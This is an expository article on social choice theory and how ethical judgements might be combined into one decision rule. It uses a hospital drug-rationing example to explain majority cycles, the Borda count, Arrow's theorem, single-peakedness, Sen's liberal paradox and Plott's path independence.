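# Social choice theory and the aggregation of ethical judgements into a single decision rule

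## What it means to combine ethical judgements

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can combine its members' differing votes, rankings or judgements into one collective result. Much of the work concerns elections and economic welfare, but the same tools apply when people disagree about what is right and an institution still has to act on a single rule. An ethical judgement here is a person's view of what people ought to do or which outcome is morally better, as distinct from what would benefit that person.

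Two Frenchmen founded the field in the 1780s. Jean-Charles de Borda defended a points system for elections, and Nicolas de Condorcet defended majority votes between pairs of options but also discovered that majority preferences can form a cycle. The American economist Kenneth Arrow gave the subject its modern form in 1951. He considered a whole class of voting methods, set out a short list of mild-looking conditions that a good method should meet, and proved that no method in the class meets them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Arrow's way of working from stated conditions probably has more influence today than the theorem itself.

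### One hospital, one rule

Suppose a hospital receives fewer courses of a drug each week than its patients need. Some staff and patients think the drug should go to whoever would gain the most years of life. Others would treat the sickest first. A third group holds that only a lottery among the eligible patients treats them as equals. They all agree on the medical facts, so better data will not end the argument. The hospital also cannot let each doctor follow her own conscience, because a patient's chances would then depend on who was on duty.

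A profile is the full list of everyone's rankings. An aggregation rule takes any admissible profile and returns a collective ranking, choice or set of judgements. This definition is broad enough to include "do whatever the chief surgeon prefers", since that gives an answer for every profile. Even with only three people voting on two options, there are eight possible profiles and three possible results for each (one option, the other, or a tie), which makes 3⁸ = 6,561 different aggregation rules. Most of them are absurd, and theorists impose conditions to exclude those.

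A decision rule is an instruction that covers every situation that may arise. Its input is the facts of a case, such as how many doses are in the cupboard and who is waiting for them, whereas an aggregation rule takes people's views as its input. The hospital needs a decision rule and hopes to get one by aggregating people's views.

A single vote does not determine a decision rule. Suppose that on Monday the staff vote to give the last dose to a man who would otherwise die within days, ahead of a woman who stands to gain more years but can wait a month. This vote fits both "sickest first" and "most years gained, except that a patient who can safely wait gives way to one who cannot". The two rules may lead to different choices on Thursday, when there are two doses for three patients, none of whom can wait. Further votes would eliminate some candidate rules but would not leave only one, because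 new combinations of patients keep turning up.

The formal definition of an aggregation rule does not show how to extend the rule to new situations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a rule is strictly a table of inputs and outputs for a fixed set of people and a fixed decision problem, so majority rule among three people is a different mathematical object from majority rule among two. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2016) proposes that if everyone ranks the options in a new situation in the same pattern as in an old one, the collective ranking must keep the same pattern too. This condition would stop the hospital from using majority rule one day and the chief surgeon's opinion another. However, it applies only after people have ranked the new options, which nobody has done on a busy night.

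The hospital has roughly two options. It can ask people to vote on whole decision rules, but they won't foresee everything those rules will require. Or it can ask them to vote on sample cases and extrapolate from the results, but then much depends on a method of extrapolation that nobody voted for.

### Majority rule, the Borda count and the cycle

Suppose the hospital puts whole rules on the ballot. Call them A (most years gained), B (sickest first) and C (lottery).

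If A and B were the only options, there would be a strong case for majority rule, which selects the option with more votes and declares a tie when the votes are equal. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions: it works for every possible combination of votes, it treats all voters alike, it treats both options alike, and a voter who switches to an option never harms it and always breaks a tie in its favour. Any other rule for two options violates at least one of these conditions. For example, a hospital that requires a two-thirds vote to abandon its present practice does not treat the options alike. It may have good reason for this if change is costly or a mistake would be hard to undo.

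With three options the natural extension is to hold a majority vote on each pair. An option that beats every other in these head-to-head votes is a Condorcet winner, and where one exists it has an obvious claim to be the group's choice. There may not be one. Take a committee of three:

| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A | B | C |
| Nurse | B | C | A |
| Patient | C | A | B |

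Suppose a doctor, a nurse and a patient on a hospital committee each rank three ethical rules, A, B and C. The doctor and the patient put A above B, the doctor and the nurse put B above C, and the nurse and the patient put C above A. Together, these two-to-one majorities form a circle, known as a majority cycle. Each member's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined. If the committee votes on two rules first and then sets the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the agenda effectively chooses which rule the hospital adopts.

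The Borda count gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot, then adds the points. Ranking options by their totals cannot produce a circle, but it can produce a tie. On this committee, A, B and C get three points each. That seems a fair reflection of a perfectly symmetrical disagreement, but it leaves the hospital without a rule.

The two methods can also contradict each other when both give a clear answer. If the committee grows to five, three members might rank A above B above C, the lottery, while two rank B above C above A. A is the Condorcet winner, since it beats each of the others by three votes to two. But B wins the Borda count with seven points, against six for A and two for C. If the lottery is removed, A wins the Borda count by three points to two, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. A defender of Borda will say that the lottery's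 inclusion matters because it shows that two members think A is worse than even a lottery, while nobody ranks B last. A defender of Condorcet will reply that three of the five members judge A to be fairer than B, and that their opinion of lotteries has no bearing on that. Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives rules out this kind of dependence on a third option, and the Borda count violates it.

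### Interests and judgements

The rankings discussed so far could express either people's interests or their ethical judgements, and the two can conflict. A 70-year-old patient may judge that a 30-year-old should get the drug first, even though she would then go without it herself. The hospital therefore has to know which kind of ranking it is collecting. In 1977, the economist Amartya Sen distinguished combining people's interests from combining their judgements about what is right.

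On Adler's account, a preference is a guide to someone's interest only if it is informed, rational and self-interested. A moral preference should also be informed and rational, but it has to be impartial. The seventy-year-old's wish for the drug is self-interested, which makes it good evidence about her welfare but disqualifies it as a judgement about fairness.

The methods also differ. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) argues that voting procedures are natural for elections, referendums and committee decisions but quite unsuitable for assessing social welfare. He gives two reasons. First, people who do not vote have no direct effect on the result, but an assessment of welfare must take them into account. In the hospital, that would include every patient too ill to fill in a ballot. Second, a ballot shows only how a voter ranks the options, so it cannot be used to compare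 one person's gain with another's. If a new rule would slightly shorten the wait for two patients but take twenty years off the life of a third, the three would approve it two to one if each voted in their own interest.

Sen adds that majority rule tends to be thoroughly inconsistent when people vote for their own shares, as in dividing a cake. Suppose three patients vote on how to divide six doses, each wanting as many as possible. A division of 3, 3 and 0 loses to 0, 4 and 2, because the second and third patients both gain. That division loses to 2, 0 and 4, which the first and third patients prefer, and 2, 0 and 4 loses in turn to the original 3, 3 and 0. This does not require an unusual pattern of opinion, because two patients can always outvote the other one and take some of that patient's doses. Judgements of fairness need not conflict in this way. Sen notes that an electorate can be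 close to unanimous about a matter of national outrage, such as a government's failure to prevent a famine, and that general attitudes to equity or justice can make majority decisions more coherent. Such attitudes do not guarantee coherence, because the doctor, the nurse and the patient in the table were all voting on principle.

A method that works for combining interests can fail for combining judgements. Adding up gains and losses makes sense for welfare, because someone with more at stake should count for more in the total. If opinions about fairness were combined the same way, the people who stood to gain most from a particular answer would have the most say, even though having more to gain does not make them better judges of what is fair.

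Even agreement works differently for moral judgements than for interests. Suppose a change in the ward's routine makes one patient better off and leaves the others unaffected. Most people who care about welfare would call that an improvement without further argument. Now suppose one committee member judges the new routine morally better, while all the others judge the two routines morally equal. Both cases have the same form, with one strict preference and everyone else indifferent. But in the second case the other members disagree with their colleague, because they hold that neither routine is better. For this reason, Adler does not assume from the start that the single strict preference should decide the moral case, though he accepts the corresponding principle for interests.

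### Where the demand for a collective ranking comes from

None of this explains why anyone should combine moral views. A person who thinks "sickest first" is simply correct may see no more reason to poll the staff about it than about the boiling point of water. Adler's answer is that social choice theory "is not itself the source of these problems". The theory consists of results about which conditions can hold together. The reasons for wanting a collective ranking, and for counting these people and these options, have to come from ethics, political theory and practice, or metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true.

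An ethical reason for aggregation might be the belief that an outcome is better if it is better for some people and worse for none. Anyone who believes this, and also that a person's considered preferences show what is good for her, already has interests to combine. The political reason is more modest. Hospitals, courts and parliaments leave some decisions to groups, and almost every moral theory allows them to. Those groups need a voting rule, whether their members vote from conscience or from self-interest.

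Adler develops the metaethical reason, which he finds hardly anyone had examined. Some philosophers hold that moral facts consist in what suitably idealised people would prefer. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. An ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine any situation vividly, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. The philosopher Michael Smith has argued that all such idealised people would agree, in which case there is nothing to aggregate. If they could still disagree, the theory needs an aggregation rule to determine what the moral facts are.

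To derive that rule, Adler requires that unanimous preferences determine the ranking, that all advisors count equally, and that the moral comparison of two options depend only on how the advisors rank those two. He also requires the resulting ranking to be transitive, so that it never runs in a circle, but allows it to leave some pairs unranked. If every combination of rankings is possible and there are more than two options, only one rule meets these conditions, which he calls the Unanimity Rule. Under this rule, one option is at least as good as another only if every advisor thinks so. Where two advisors strictly disagree, the pair is unranked, meaning that neither option is better and they are not equally good. The committee examples show that majority rule can produce a cycle and that the Borda count lets the lottery affect the comparison of A with B, so neither method meets the conditions.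 Adler concedes that the condition that excludes Borda is the most controversial on his list.

This result may be tolerable in a theory of moral truth, since some moral questions may have no answer, but it doesn't help the hospital. The doctor, the nurse and the patient disagree about every pair of rules, so the Unanimity Rule would leave all three rules unranked and the drug unused. The hospital needs an answer because it has to act, so its problem is political in Adler's classification, even though the views it is collecting are moral.

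The reason for combining judgements also affects which conditions are reasonable. Adler gives all advisors equal weight because, on the theory he is examining, their preferences determine the moral facts. He observes that if people's views were only evidence of independent moral facts, some people might be better judges than others, and equal weight would lose its justification. Suppose a hospital lets staff and patients vote on how it treats people. If it does so because they have a right to a say, it has grounds for counting them equally. If it is trying to find the right answer, it has no such grounds until it finds out whose judgement is more reliable, and the staff and patients may well disagree about that too.

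## Arrow's theorem and its conditions

Majority voting on pairs can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Borda count can reverse its ranking of two options because of how voters rank a third. Arrow proved that no method can avoid both faults while also meeting three other modest-looking conditions.

The theorem covered moral views from the beginning. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow separated a person's tastes, which concern her own consumption, from her values, which also include her standards of fairness, and used values as the input. Someone who believes in equality, for instance, might rank societies by how evenly they share income. Condorcet's paradox also had a moral subject. According to Suzumura's *Introduction* to the *Handbook of Social Choice and Welfare* (2002), Condorcet's first extended illustration used three opinions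 about trade: that any restriction on commerce is unjust, that only restrictions made by general laws can be just, and that restrictions made by particular orders can be just.

### The theorem

Take a fixed set of at least three options and a fixed, finite group of two or more people, each of whom ranks all the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives, the theorem is that no aggregation rule meets all five of these conditions:

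- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile of such rankings.
- Collective rationality: the result is always complete (of any two options, one is at least as good as the other) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z).
- Unanimity: if everyone ranks x strictly above y, the collective ranking does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if each person ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the collective ranking of x against y is the same in both.
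- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever everyone else thinks.

Three options can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so a committee of three can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles, and universal domain requires the decision rule to give an answer for each. Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except collective rationality. The Borda count fails only independence, and a rule that copies the chief surgeon's ranking fails only non-dictatorship.

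### A proof by decisive groups

The proof below uses the idea of a decisive group, which is also central to *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021). A group is decisive for x over y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all the group's members do, regardless of how anyone else ranks them. Unanimity makes the whole committee decisive for every pair. If a rule also meets the first two conditions and independence, smaller and smaller groups are also decisive for every pair, down to a single person.

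The first step, which *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) calls field expansion, extends a group's power from one pair to all pairs. Suppose a group gets its way on A over B even when everyone outside it ranks B above A. Now suppose the members rank A above B above C, while the outsiders rank B above both A and C, with A and C in any order. The collective ranking puts A above B because the group gets its way on that pair, and B above C because everyone does. By transitivity, it puts A above C. By independence, this result can depend only on how people rank A against C, and the outsiders could rank them either way. So the group is decisive for A over C.

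The first option in the pair can be replaced using a similar profile. Suppose the members rank C above A above B, while the outsiders rank both B and C above A, with B and C in either order. The social ranking puts C above A because everyone does, and A above B because the group has the power to decide that pair, so it must also put C above B. Repeating the two replacements extends the group's power to every pair in both directions, including B over A.

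This step means that a rule cannot divide authority by subject, a consequence that the individual conditions do not suggest. A hospital might want the nurse's view to settle comparisons about patients' comfort and the doctor's view to settle those about survival. Independence alone would allow this, since it lets a rule treat different pairs of options differently. The other conditions rule it out when combined with independence, because anyone who can then settle one pair against universal opposition can settle every pair.

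The second step shrinks the decisive group. Suppose the doctor and the nurse are together decisive, and the three rankings are those that produced the majority cycle: A-B-C for the doctor, B-C-A for the nurse and C-A-B for the patient. The doctor and the nurse both rank B above C, so the collective ranking must as well. It must also compare A with C. If it puts A above C, it matches the doctor's view against that of the other two. If it does not, then C is at least as good as A, and since B is above C, transitivity puts B above A, which matches the nurse's view against that of the other two. Either way, the collective ranking of one pair follows one person against everyone else. By independence, it does so whenever each person ranks that pair the same way as here, and by the first step that person is decisive for every pair.

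In a larger committee, the doctor stands for one part of a decisive group, the nurse for the rest of it, and the patient for everybody outside. One of the two parts must be decisive. The argument also works when nobody is outside the group, so it can start with the whole committee and split each decisive group in turn. Because the number of people is finite, the splitting ends with a single decisive person, which violates non-dictatorship, whereas with infinitely many people it might never end.

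The second step uses Condorcet's cyclical profile. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) builds this link into the theorem by stating that any rule that meets the other four conditions must violate transitivity for some profile.

Arrow proved his original result for two people, and the last part of his proof shows that declaring a tie wherever they disagree can lead to a contradiction. Suppose the doctor ranks A-B-C and the nurse ranks C-A-B. Both put A above B, so the group ranking does too. They disagree about B and C, so those two tie, which puts A above C. But they also disagree about A and C, so those two should tie as well. Adler's Unanimity Rule avoids the contradiction by leaving disputed pairs unranked instead of tied, so it does not satisfy completeness.

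### The conditions as moral demands

Arrow called his conditions value judgements that people could question. The best arguments for and against them sometimes differ depending on whether the rankings express moral judgements or wants.

Arrow defended universal domain on the grounds that we may not know people's preferences when we choose a rule. A hospital that designs its procedure before it knows what the staff think, for example, needs a rule that can handle whatever they turn out to think. A second reason applies to moral rankings, because excluding one in advance rules out a moral view before anyone has argued for it. Arrow pointed out that deciding which preferences are relevant is itself a value judgement. His formal framework cannot distinguish a landowner's dislike of factory smoke from the same landowner's horror that another religion exists far away.

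Ruling out moral rankings that nobody holds does very little to avoid Arrow's result. Hardly anyone thinks the drug should go to whoever would benefit least, so a rule doesn't need to handle a committee that thinks so. But the proof requires only three options that people might rank in any order, and giving the drug to those who would gain the most years, giving it to the sickest first, and holding a lottery seem to qualify.

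The condition of unrestricted domain is harder to justify if the inputs are principles instead of people. A single doctor who weighs benefit, urgency and fairness also has three rankings to combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem does not apply to the doctor's decision. Unlike a colleague, whose ranking could change, a moral criterion can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a method for weighing criteria need not handle every possible profile of rankings.

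Collective rationality reflects Arrow's picture of a group that ranks everything once and then takes the highest option available on each occasion. If the lottery becomes impracticable one week, the hospital should be able to find its second choice in the same ranking. The condition also has a moral argument behind it. Most people assume that "morally better than" cannot run in a circle, so a circular result could not be a true account of which rules are better. But the economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had transferred a property of individual choice to groups. The objection has some force here, because the committee has no moral outlook of its own. It needs a settlement among people who will go on disagreeing, and a fair settlement might not have the structure of one person's beliefs. Some theorists therefore ask for less than a transitive ranking, as Charles Plott did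 in his work on rules of choice.

Unanimity seems the safest of the five conditions. Arrow later called it "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). That defence is about wants, and a better one for moral judgements is that a hospital that overrode its members' unanimous view would be acting on a comparison none of them believes. The members could all be wrong, but knowing that doesn't give the hospital a way to find out when they are.

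A subtler problem is agreement that rests on incompatible reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Moral judgements can agree in a similar way. A doctor might judge a new points system fairer than the old one because she expects it to favour the young, while a nurse agrees with her because he expects it to favour the old. One of them has misread the system, and they would stop agreeing once they discovered the mistake.

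In 1970 Sen showed that, given universal domain, unanimity also conflicts with letting even two people each decide one private matter. For example, there might be a single dose of a treatment that Anna considers immoral. She would prefer that nobody took it, but would rather take it herself than let Ben take it. Ben approves of the treatment and, because Anna is sicker, would most like her to have it, then himself, then nobody. If Anna decides about her own body, "nobody" ranks above "Anna". If Ben decides about his, "Ben" ranks above "nobody". But both rank "Anna" above "Ben", so the combined ranking is circular. The conflict arises because each has views about what the other should do. Moral judgements often concern other people's conduct, so unanimity is somewhat riskier for them than for wants that concern only oneself.

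Non-dictatorship has attracted little criticism, although Arrow's definition can count a follower as a dictator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three in which one member, Zelig, always adopts the views of whoever sits nearest. He is therefore on the winning side of every majority vote, which makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition. This can happen only because his habit restricts the possible preference profiles. Under universal domain, a dictator prevails even when everybody else disagrees. Someone who believes in a moral authority, religious or academic, might accept that in principle, but they would have to accept it for every pair of options, including those on which the authority has only a faint preference and everyone else is sure of the opposite.

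### Five voters and a third option

The committee of five shows how the Borda count breaks independence. The first row below gives the members' original rankings of A (most years gained), B (sickest first) and C (the lottery). In the second row, the two members who favour B have moved C from second place to last.

| Profile | Three members | Two members | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A-B-C | B-C-A | A 6, B 7, C 2 |
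| Second | A-B-C | B-A-C | A 8, B 7, C 0 |

In both rows, three members prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, yet B comes first in one row and A in the other. This strictly violates independence, which applies to two profiles over the same set of options.

Removing the lottery altogether is a slightly different test, and which condition fails depends on how the hospital then chooses between A and B. If it keeps the original Borda ranking, it adopts B because of what people thought about a rule it can no longer use, which violates independence. If it recounts the ballots with only A and B on them, A wins and the lottery has no influence, so independence holds. But the hospital then chooses B when all three rules are available and A when only these two are, which violates collective rationality because no single ranking produces both choices.

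Arrow himself confused removing an option with changing people's rankings. He defended independence with the case of a candidate who dies after the vote, and said that the result should depend only on how people ranked the survivors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the death reduces the set of options without changing anyone's ranking, whereas independence concerns a change in the profile of rankings.

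A better argument for independence is that without it people can gain by misreporting their views. Suppose the second row of the table gives everyone's honest opinions, with A ahead by eight points to seven. The two supporters of B can reverse this by pretending to think A is worse than the lottery, which turns the second row into the first. Suzumura recounts that when critics raised this problem, Borda replied that his scheme was "only intended for honest men". Moral conviction doesn't guarantee such honesty, since someone who is sure that A is unjust may think that stopping it justifies a false ballot.

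The argument against independence is that the third option may be relevant. Gerry Mackie's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the American presidential election of 2000. Voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln are irrelevant to comparing Al Gore with George W. Bush, but independence also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader. Those may be relevant, since he was on the ballot. The economist Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls Arrow's idea of imposing independence on every ethical method of aggregation unfortunate, and blames it on an unreflective logical positivism. Greaves and Lederman (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, also recommend giving up independence when combining people's differing preferences about whose life, with whose tastes, it would be better to have.

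Marc Fleurbaey objects that Arrow's independence condition excludes rules that favour envy-free divisions. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, while Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. The division is envy-free if neither would rather have the other's basket. Checking this requires knowing how each of them ranks the actual division against a swap. Under independence, though, a comparison of two divisions can depend only on how people rank those two.

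This objection is serious when the inputs are interests but weaker when they are judgements, because a committee member who cares about envy can take it into account before she ranks the two divisions. Arrow similarly conceded that independence is more doubtful for tastes than for values, though he was inclined to keep it even for tastes. If everyone agreed that wine-lovers should get more wine and less bread, and all the wine were then destroyed, he did not think the wine-lovers would have any claim to extra bread.

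For moral rankings, then, the case against independence rests mainly on the Borda defender's point that the lottery's position is evidence of how members judge A and B. But the two members who ranked the lottery above A may strongly object to A or may just like lotteries. If the hospital wants to know how strongly people object, it would do better to ask them, though Arrow's framework accepts only rankings and could not use the answers.

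Some violations of Arrow's conditions are worse than others. Almost all familiar voting rules for three or more options violate independence, including plurality rule, which ranks options by first places alone. If 34 per cent of voters rank A-B-C, 33 per cent B-C-A and 33 per cent C-B-A, plurality rule selects A, which 66 per cent consider the worst of the three. The Borda count selects B, which is also the Condorcet winner. Plurality rule also violates unanimity: when everyone ranks A-B-C, it ties B with C, because neither has any first places. Counting violations is a poor way to compare rules, however, because a fixed ranking that ignores all voters violates only unanimity and the Borda count violates only independence, but few people would think them equally good.

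### Disagreement along a single line

Arrow's theorem shows that each rule fails on at least one profile, but not how often such profiles occur. Arrow stressed that the paradox "need not occur", but the political scientist William Riker later took the theorem to discredit the idea of government by the popular will. If three people each rank three options without ties, there are 6³ = 216 profiles, and majority voting produces a cycle in only 12 of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proportion of profiles that produce cycles rises with the number of people and options, but even slight regularities in people's views can make cycles much less likely than they would be if every profile were equally probable.

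In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black identified a condition, single-peakedness, that rules out cycles. A profile is single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. The line must be the same for everyone, but their favourites can be far apart.

Suppose the hospital decides to reserve some of its doses for the sickest patients and give the rest to those who would gain the most years. Five staff members have to set the reserved share, and their ideal figures are 10, 20, 40, 70 and 100 per cent. The median is 40. The members at 10, 20 and 40 would vote for 40 over any higher figure, because a higher share would be further from all three of their ideals. The members at 40, 70 and 100 would vote for it over any lower figure, so 40 is the Condorcet winner. The member at 70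 would not gain by exaggerating, since the median stays at 40 if he claims to want 100.

Black proved that when an odd number of people have single-peaked rankings, majority voting gives a complete and transitive ranking, with the median person's favourite at the top. With an even number, the ranking may not be transitive. For example, if one person ranks C-A-B and another B-C-A, their views are single-peaked along the line B, C, A, but majority voting ties A with B and B with C while putting C above A.

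The three rules cannot be arranged on a line so that the rankings of the doctor, the nurse and the patient are all single-peaked. Morreau (2025) makes this point about the same pattern of rankings in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. When everyone's ranking of three options is single-peaked, nobody puts the middle option last. But the nurse puts A last, the patient B and the doctor C, so none of the three rules can go in the middle. Sen later showed that a weaker condition is enough to avoid cycles when the number of voters is odd. Among any three options, there must be one that nobody puts last, one that nobody puts first, or one that nobody puts in the middle.

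Moral views are likely to fit this pattern on some questions. Black thought single-peaked preferences likely on numerical matters such as the school-leaving age (quoted in Vlek, *Duncan Black*). Many moral disputes are about a number once people agree on the principles, as with the share of doses to reserve. The hospital's original question is different because the three rules prioritise benefit, urgency and an equal chance respectively. A person might care about all three and rank them in any order, and no rule is inherently a compromise between the other two.

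Black's guarantee no longer holds with more than one dimension, but Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) showed in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that, under certain conditions, nothing can beat the average voter's favourite option if a challenger needs 64 per cent of the vote. The hospital could have a stable rule with that threshold, but it might have to keep the rule even when 60 per cent of its staff preferred a particular alternative.

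Discussion might bring people's views closer to a single line. Several political theorists have suggested that people who deliberate can come to agree on what they disagree about, even if they do not agree on the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites deliberative polls, in which researchers recorded participants' rankings before and after group discussion, as consistent with this, but notes that more evidence is needed. Discussion seems less promising for the hospital, where people are mostly arguing about which dimension to use. A patient who believes that only a lottery treats everyone as equals would give up much of her case by agreeing to discuss how many doses to reserve for the sickest.

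## Plott on turning ethical principles into rules of choice

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can meet all five of its conditions. It does not cover the earlier step of turning a moral conviction, such as that a hospital should not play favourites, into a condition precise enough to use in a proof. The American economist Charles Plott wrote about that step in *Ethics, Social Choice Theory and the Theory of Economic Policy* (1972). He complained that authors seldom tried to relate their results to the problems that prompted them, and argued that most results in social choice theory have a direct policy interpretation.

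### A policy as a process

In *Ethics, Social Choice Theory and the Theory of Economic Policy*, Plott argues that we should view an economic policy as a decision process instead of a decision. When the hospital gives Monday's last dose to the man who would otherwise die, it makes a decision. Its policy is the process that turns people's views and the available options into a choice on any day. Models of social choice describe such processes because an aggregation rule gives a result for every profile, including those that never occur. Plott therefore treats policymaking as a problem of "systems design".

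An ethical complaint about a process can be sound even when nobody objects to its results. Suppose the chief surgeon picks the patients alone, and each pick happens to match what most of the staff would have chosen. The staff can still complain about what she would have done under profiles that did not occur, because she would have picked the same patients even if they had all disagreed with her.

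Plott also reinterprets Arrow's most disputed condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, arguing that it is a defining property of a political-economic process. Stated for whole menus, the condition requires a committee to choose the same options in two profiles if each member ranks the available options the same way in both. A committee deciding between two practicable rules asks its members only about those two, so their opinions of a third rule that is not on offer cannot affect the result.

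This menu version of independence is weaker than the pairwise version in Arrow's theorem, unless the committee's choices all come from a single ranking. The Borda count satisfies it if the committee recounts the ballots for each menu, even though in the committee of five this method chose B from all three rules and A from the pair. If independence is part of what a process is, the remaining question is whether the hospital should mind that its choices from different menus are inconsistent.

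However, a definition cannot settle the moral argument. The hospital could ask its staff about a rule it has already excluded and use their answers as evidence of how strongly they object to the other rules. This procedure would work whether or not it counts as a "system" in Plott's sense.

### Writing a principle as a condition

Plott's essay then discusses the concept of an "ethic" in relation to such processes. In his later survey, *Axiomatic Social Choice Theory* (1976), Plott begins by observing that democratic theory and axiomatic social choice theory share normative concerns, although the two fields developed separately, with different methods. We can get from one to the other by taking a principle stated in ordinary words and asking which processes it would exclude.

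| Principle | Condition | A process it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's view counts equally | Swapping two people's rankings never changes the choice | The chief surgeon breaks ties |
| No proposal has a head start | Swapping two options on every ballot swaps them in the result | The present rule stays unless two thirds oppose it |
| Never act against everyone | If everyone ranks x above y, the committee never chooses y while x is available | The ministry fixes the rule in advance |
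| The order of business should not matter | Dividing the options into batches never changes the final choice | Members vote on two rules at a time |

The conditions are more exact than the principles, but they can also be much weaker, so a rule that meets a condition may still violate the principle behind it. A hospital that ignores all its staff satisfies the condition for equality, because swapping two people's rankings doesn't change a decision that uses no rankings. The condition also doesn't cover who sits on the committee or whether a junior nurse dares to contradict a surgeon. A model leaves those facts out unless somebody adds them.

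### A right to decide a private matter

Sen's liberal paradox (1970) is a good test of this method because it begins with a principle that hardly anyone rejects. In the earlier example, there is a single dose of a treatment that Anna considers immoral. Anna would most like nobody to take it, but would rather take it herself than have Ben take it. Ben would most like Anna to take it, but would rather take it himself than have nobody take it.

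The principle is roughly that some matters are a person's own business. To write it as a condition, Sen had to specify who holds the right, what it covers and what effect it has. His condition requires only that at least two people each have at least one pair of options that their own preference settles, whichever option they prefer. If Anna's pair is "nobody" and "Anna", and she prefers "nobody", then the hospital may not choose "Anna" while "nobody" is available.

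When all three outcomes are available, Anna's right excludes "Anna", Ben's right to decide between "Ben" and "nobody" excludes "nobody", and unanimity excludes "Ben", so no outcome remains. The argument requires only that the hospital choose something, not independence or a transitive collective ranking, so a critic of Arrow who gives up collective rationality still faces Sen's problem. The hospital could limit Anna's right to cases where "Anna" and "nobody" are the only options, but then she would lose her right to refuse as soon as Ben joined the waiting list.

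Several philosophers and economists have tried to resolve the conflict by changing what a right is. Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people may waive a right when using it would lead to an outcome they like less. If Anna refuses the dose, Ben takes it, which she thinks is worse than taking it herself. She therefore has a reason to waive her right, and the hospital can choose "Anna", which both prefer to "Ben". But Anna still thinks the treatment is immoral, so once Ben has agreed to go without, she would rather leave the dose unused, and the hospital would have to hold her to the agreement.

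Sen took his result to weaken the case for unanimity. Anna and Ben's agreement rests on their views about each other's conduct, and a liberal might refuse to count those views. That is reasonable for wants but harder to defend for ethical judgements, since Anna's opinion of Ben's conduct is a moral opinion, and the hospital set out to collect moral opinions.

In another reply, Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights are not part of a collective ranking at all. Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura developed a formal version in *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992), which Suzumura's *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007) reprints. On this account, Anna's right is a permission to refuse the dose and does not rank the outcomes. She refuses, Ben accepts, and the result is "Ben". The contradiction disappears, but both of them still think "Anna" would have been better. This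 reply seems to fit Plott's approach best, because a permission is a feature of a process. The hospital must still decide whether to respect the permissions or to give Anna and Ben what they both judge better.

### Path independence

Arrow had defended collective rationality partly because it makes the final choice independent of the path to it. If a committee has one complete and transitive ranking, it will reach the top option however it organises its meetings. Plott required this independence directly, without requiring the committee to have such a ranking.

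A choice function C says which options the committee chooses from each menu, and it always chooses at least one. Path independence is the condition that, for any two menus S and T,

C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)).

The condition requires the committee to reach the same result whether it considers everything in S and T together (the left side) or chooses from S, chooses from T, and then chooses again among the winners (the right side). Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, gave several sets of axioms that characterise this condition for finite menus, and compared them with the usual conditions of rationality.

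Pairwise majority voting fails the test when there is a majority cycle, as with the doctor (A-B-C), the nurse (B-C-A) and the patient (C-A-B).

| Opening vote | Winner | Final vote | Rule adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

Path independence would require C({A, B, C}) to be {C} by the top row but {A} by the middle row. Treating all three as tied does not remove the contradiction, because the final vote in the top row has only one winner.

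Using a Borda count on each menu also fails, even without a cycle. When the committee of five considers all three rules at once, B wins. If it compares A with B and then puts the winner against C, A wins both rounds by three votes to two. A is a Condorcet winner, but whether the committee chooses it depends on whether it considers the rules all at once or in pairs.

Path independence was part of a broader disagreement with Arrow. In *Rationality and Relevance in Social Choice Theory*, Plott argued that people can design political and economic processes without concepts such as "social preference", "public interest" or "social welfare". He thought the reasons Arrow and the economist Paul Samuelson gave for using these concepts were misleading "if not simply wrong" and confined attention to a rather uninteresting family of processes. A hospital that shares his view can ask whether its procedure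 behaves sensibly without asking what the hospital as a whole prefers.

### What the hospital gains without a full ranking

Suppose the committee shortlists every option that is some member's favourite among those available. If the committee splits the options into batches, each member's overall favourite is also her favourite in its batch, so it reaches the final round and she picks it again. The shortlist is the same as if the committee had considered all the options at once, so the method is path independent.

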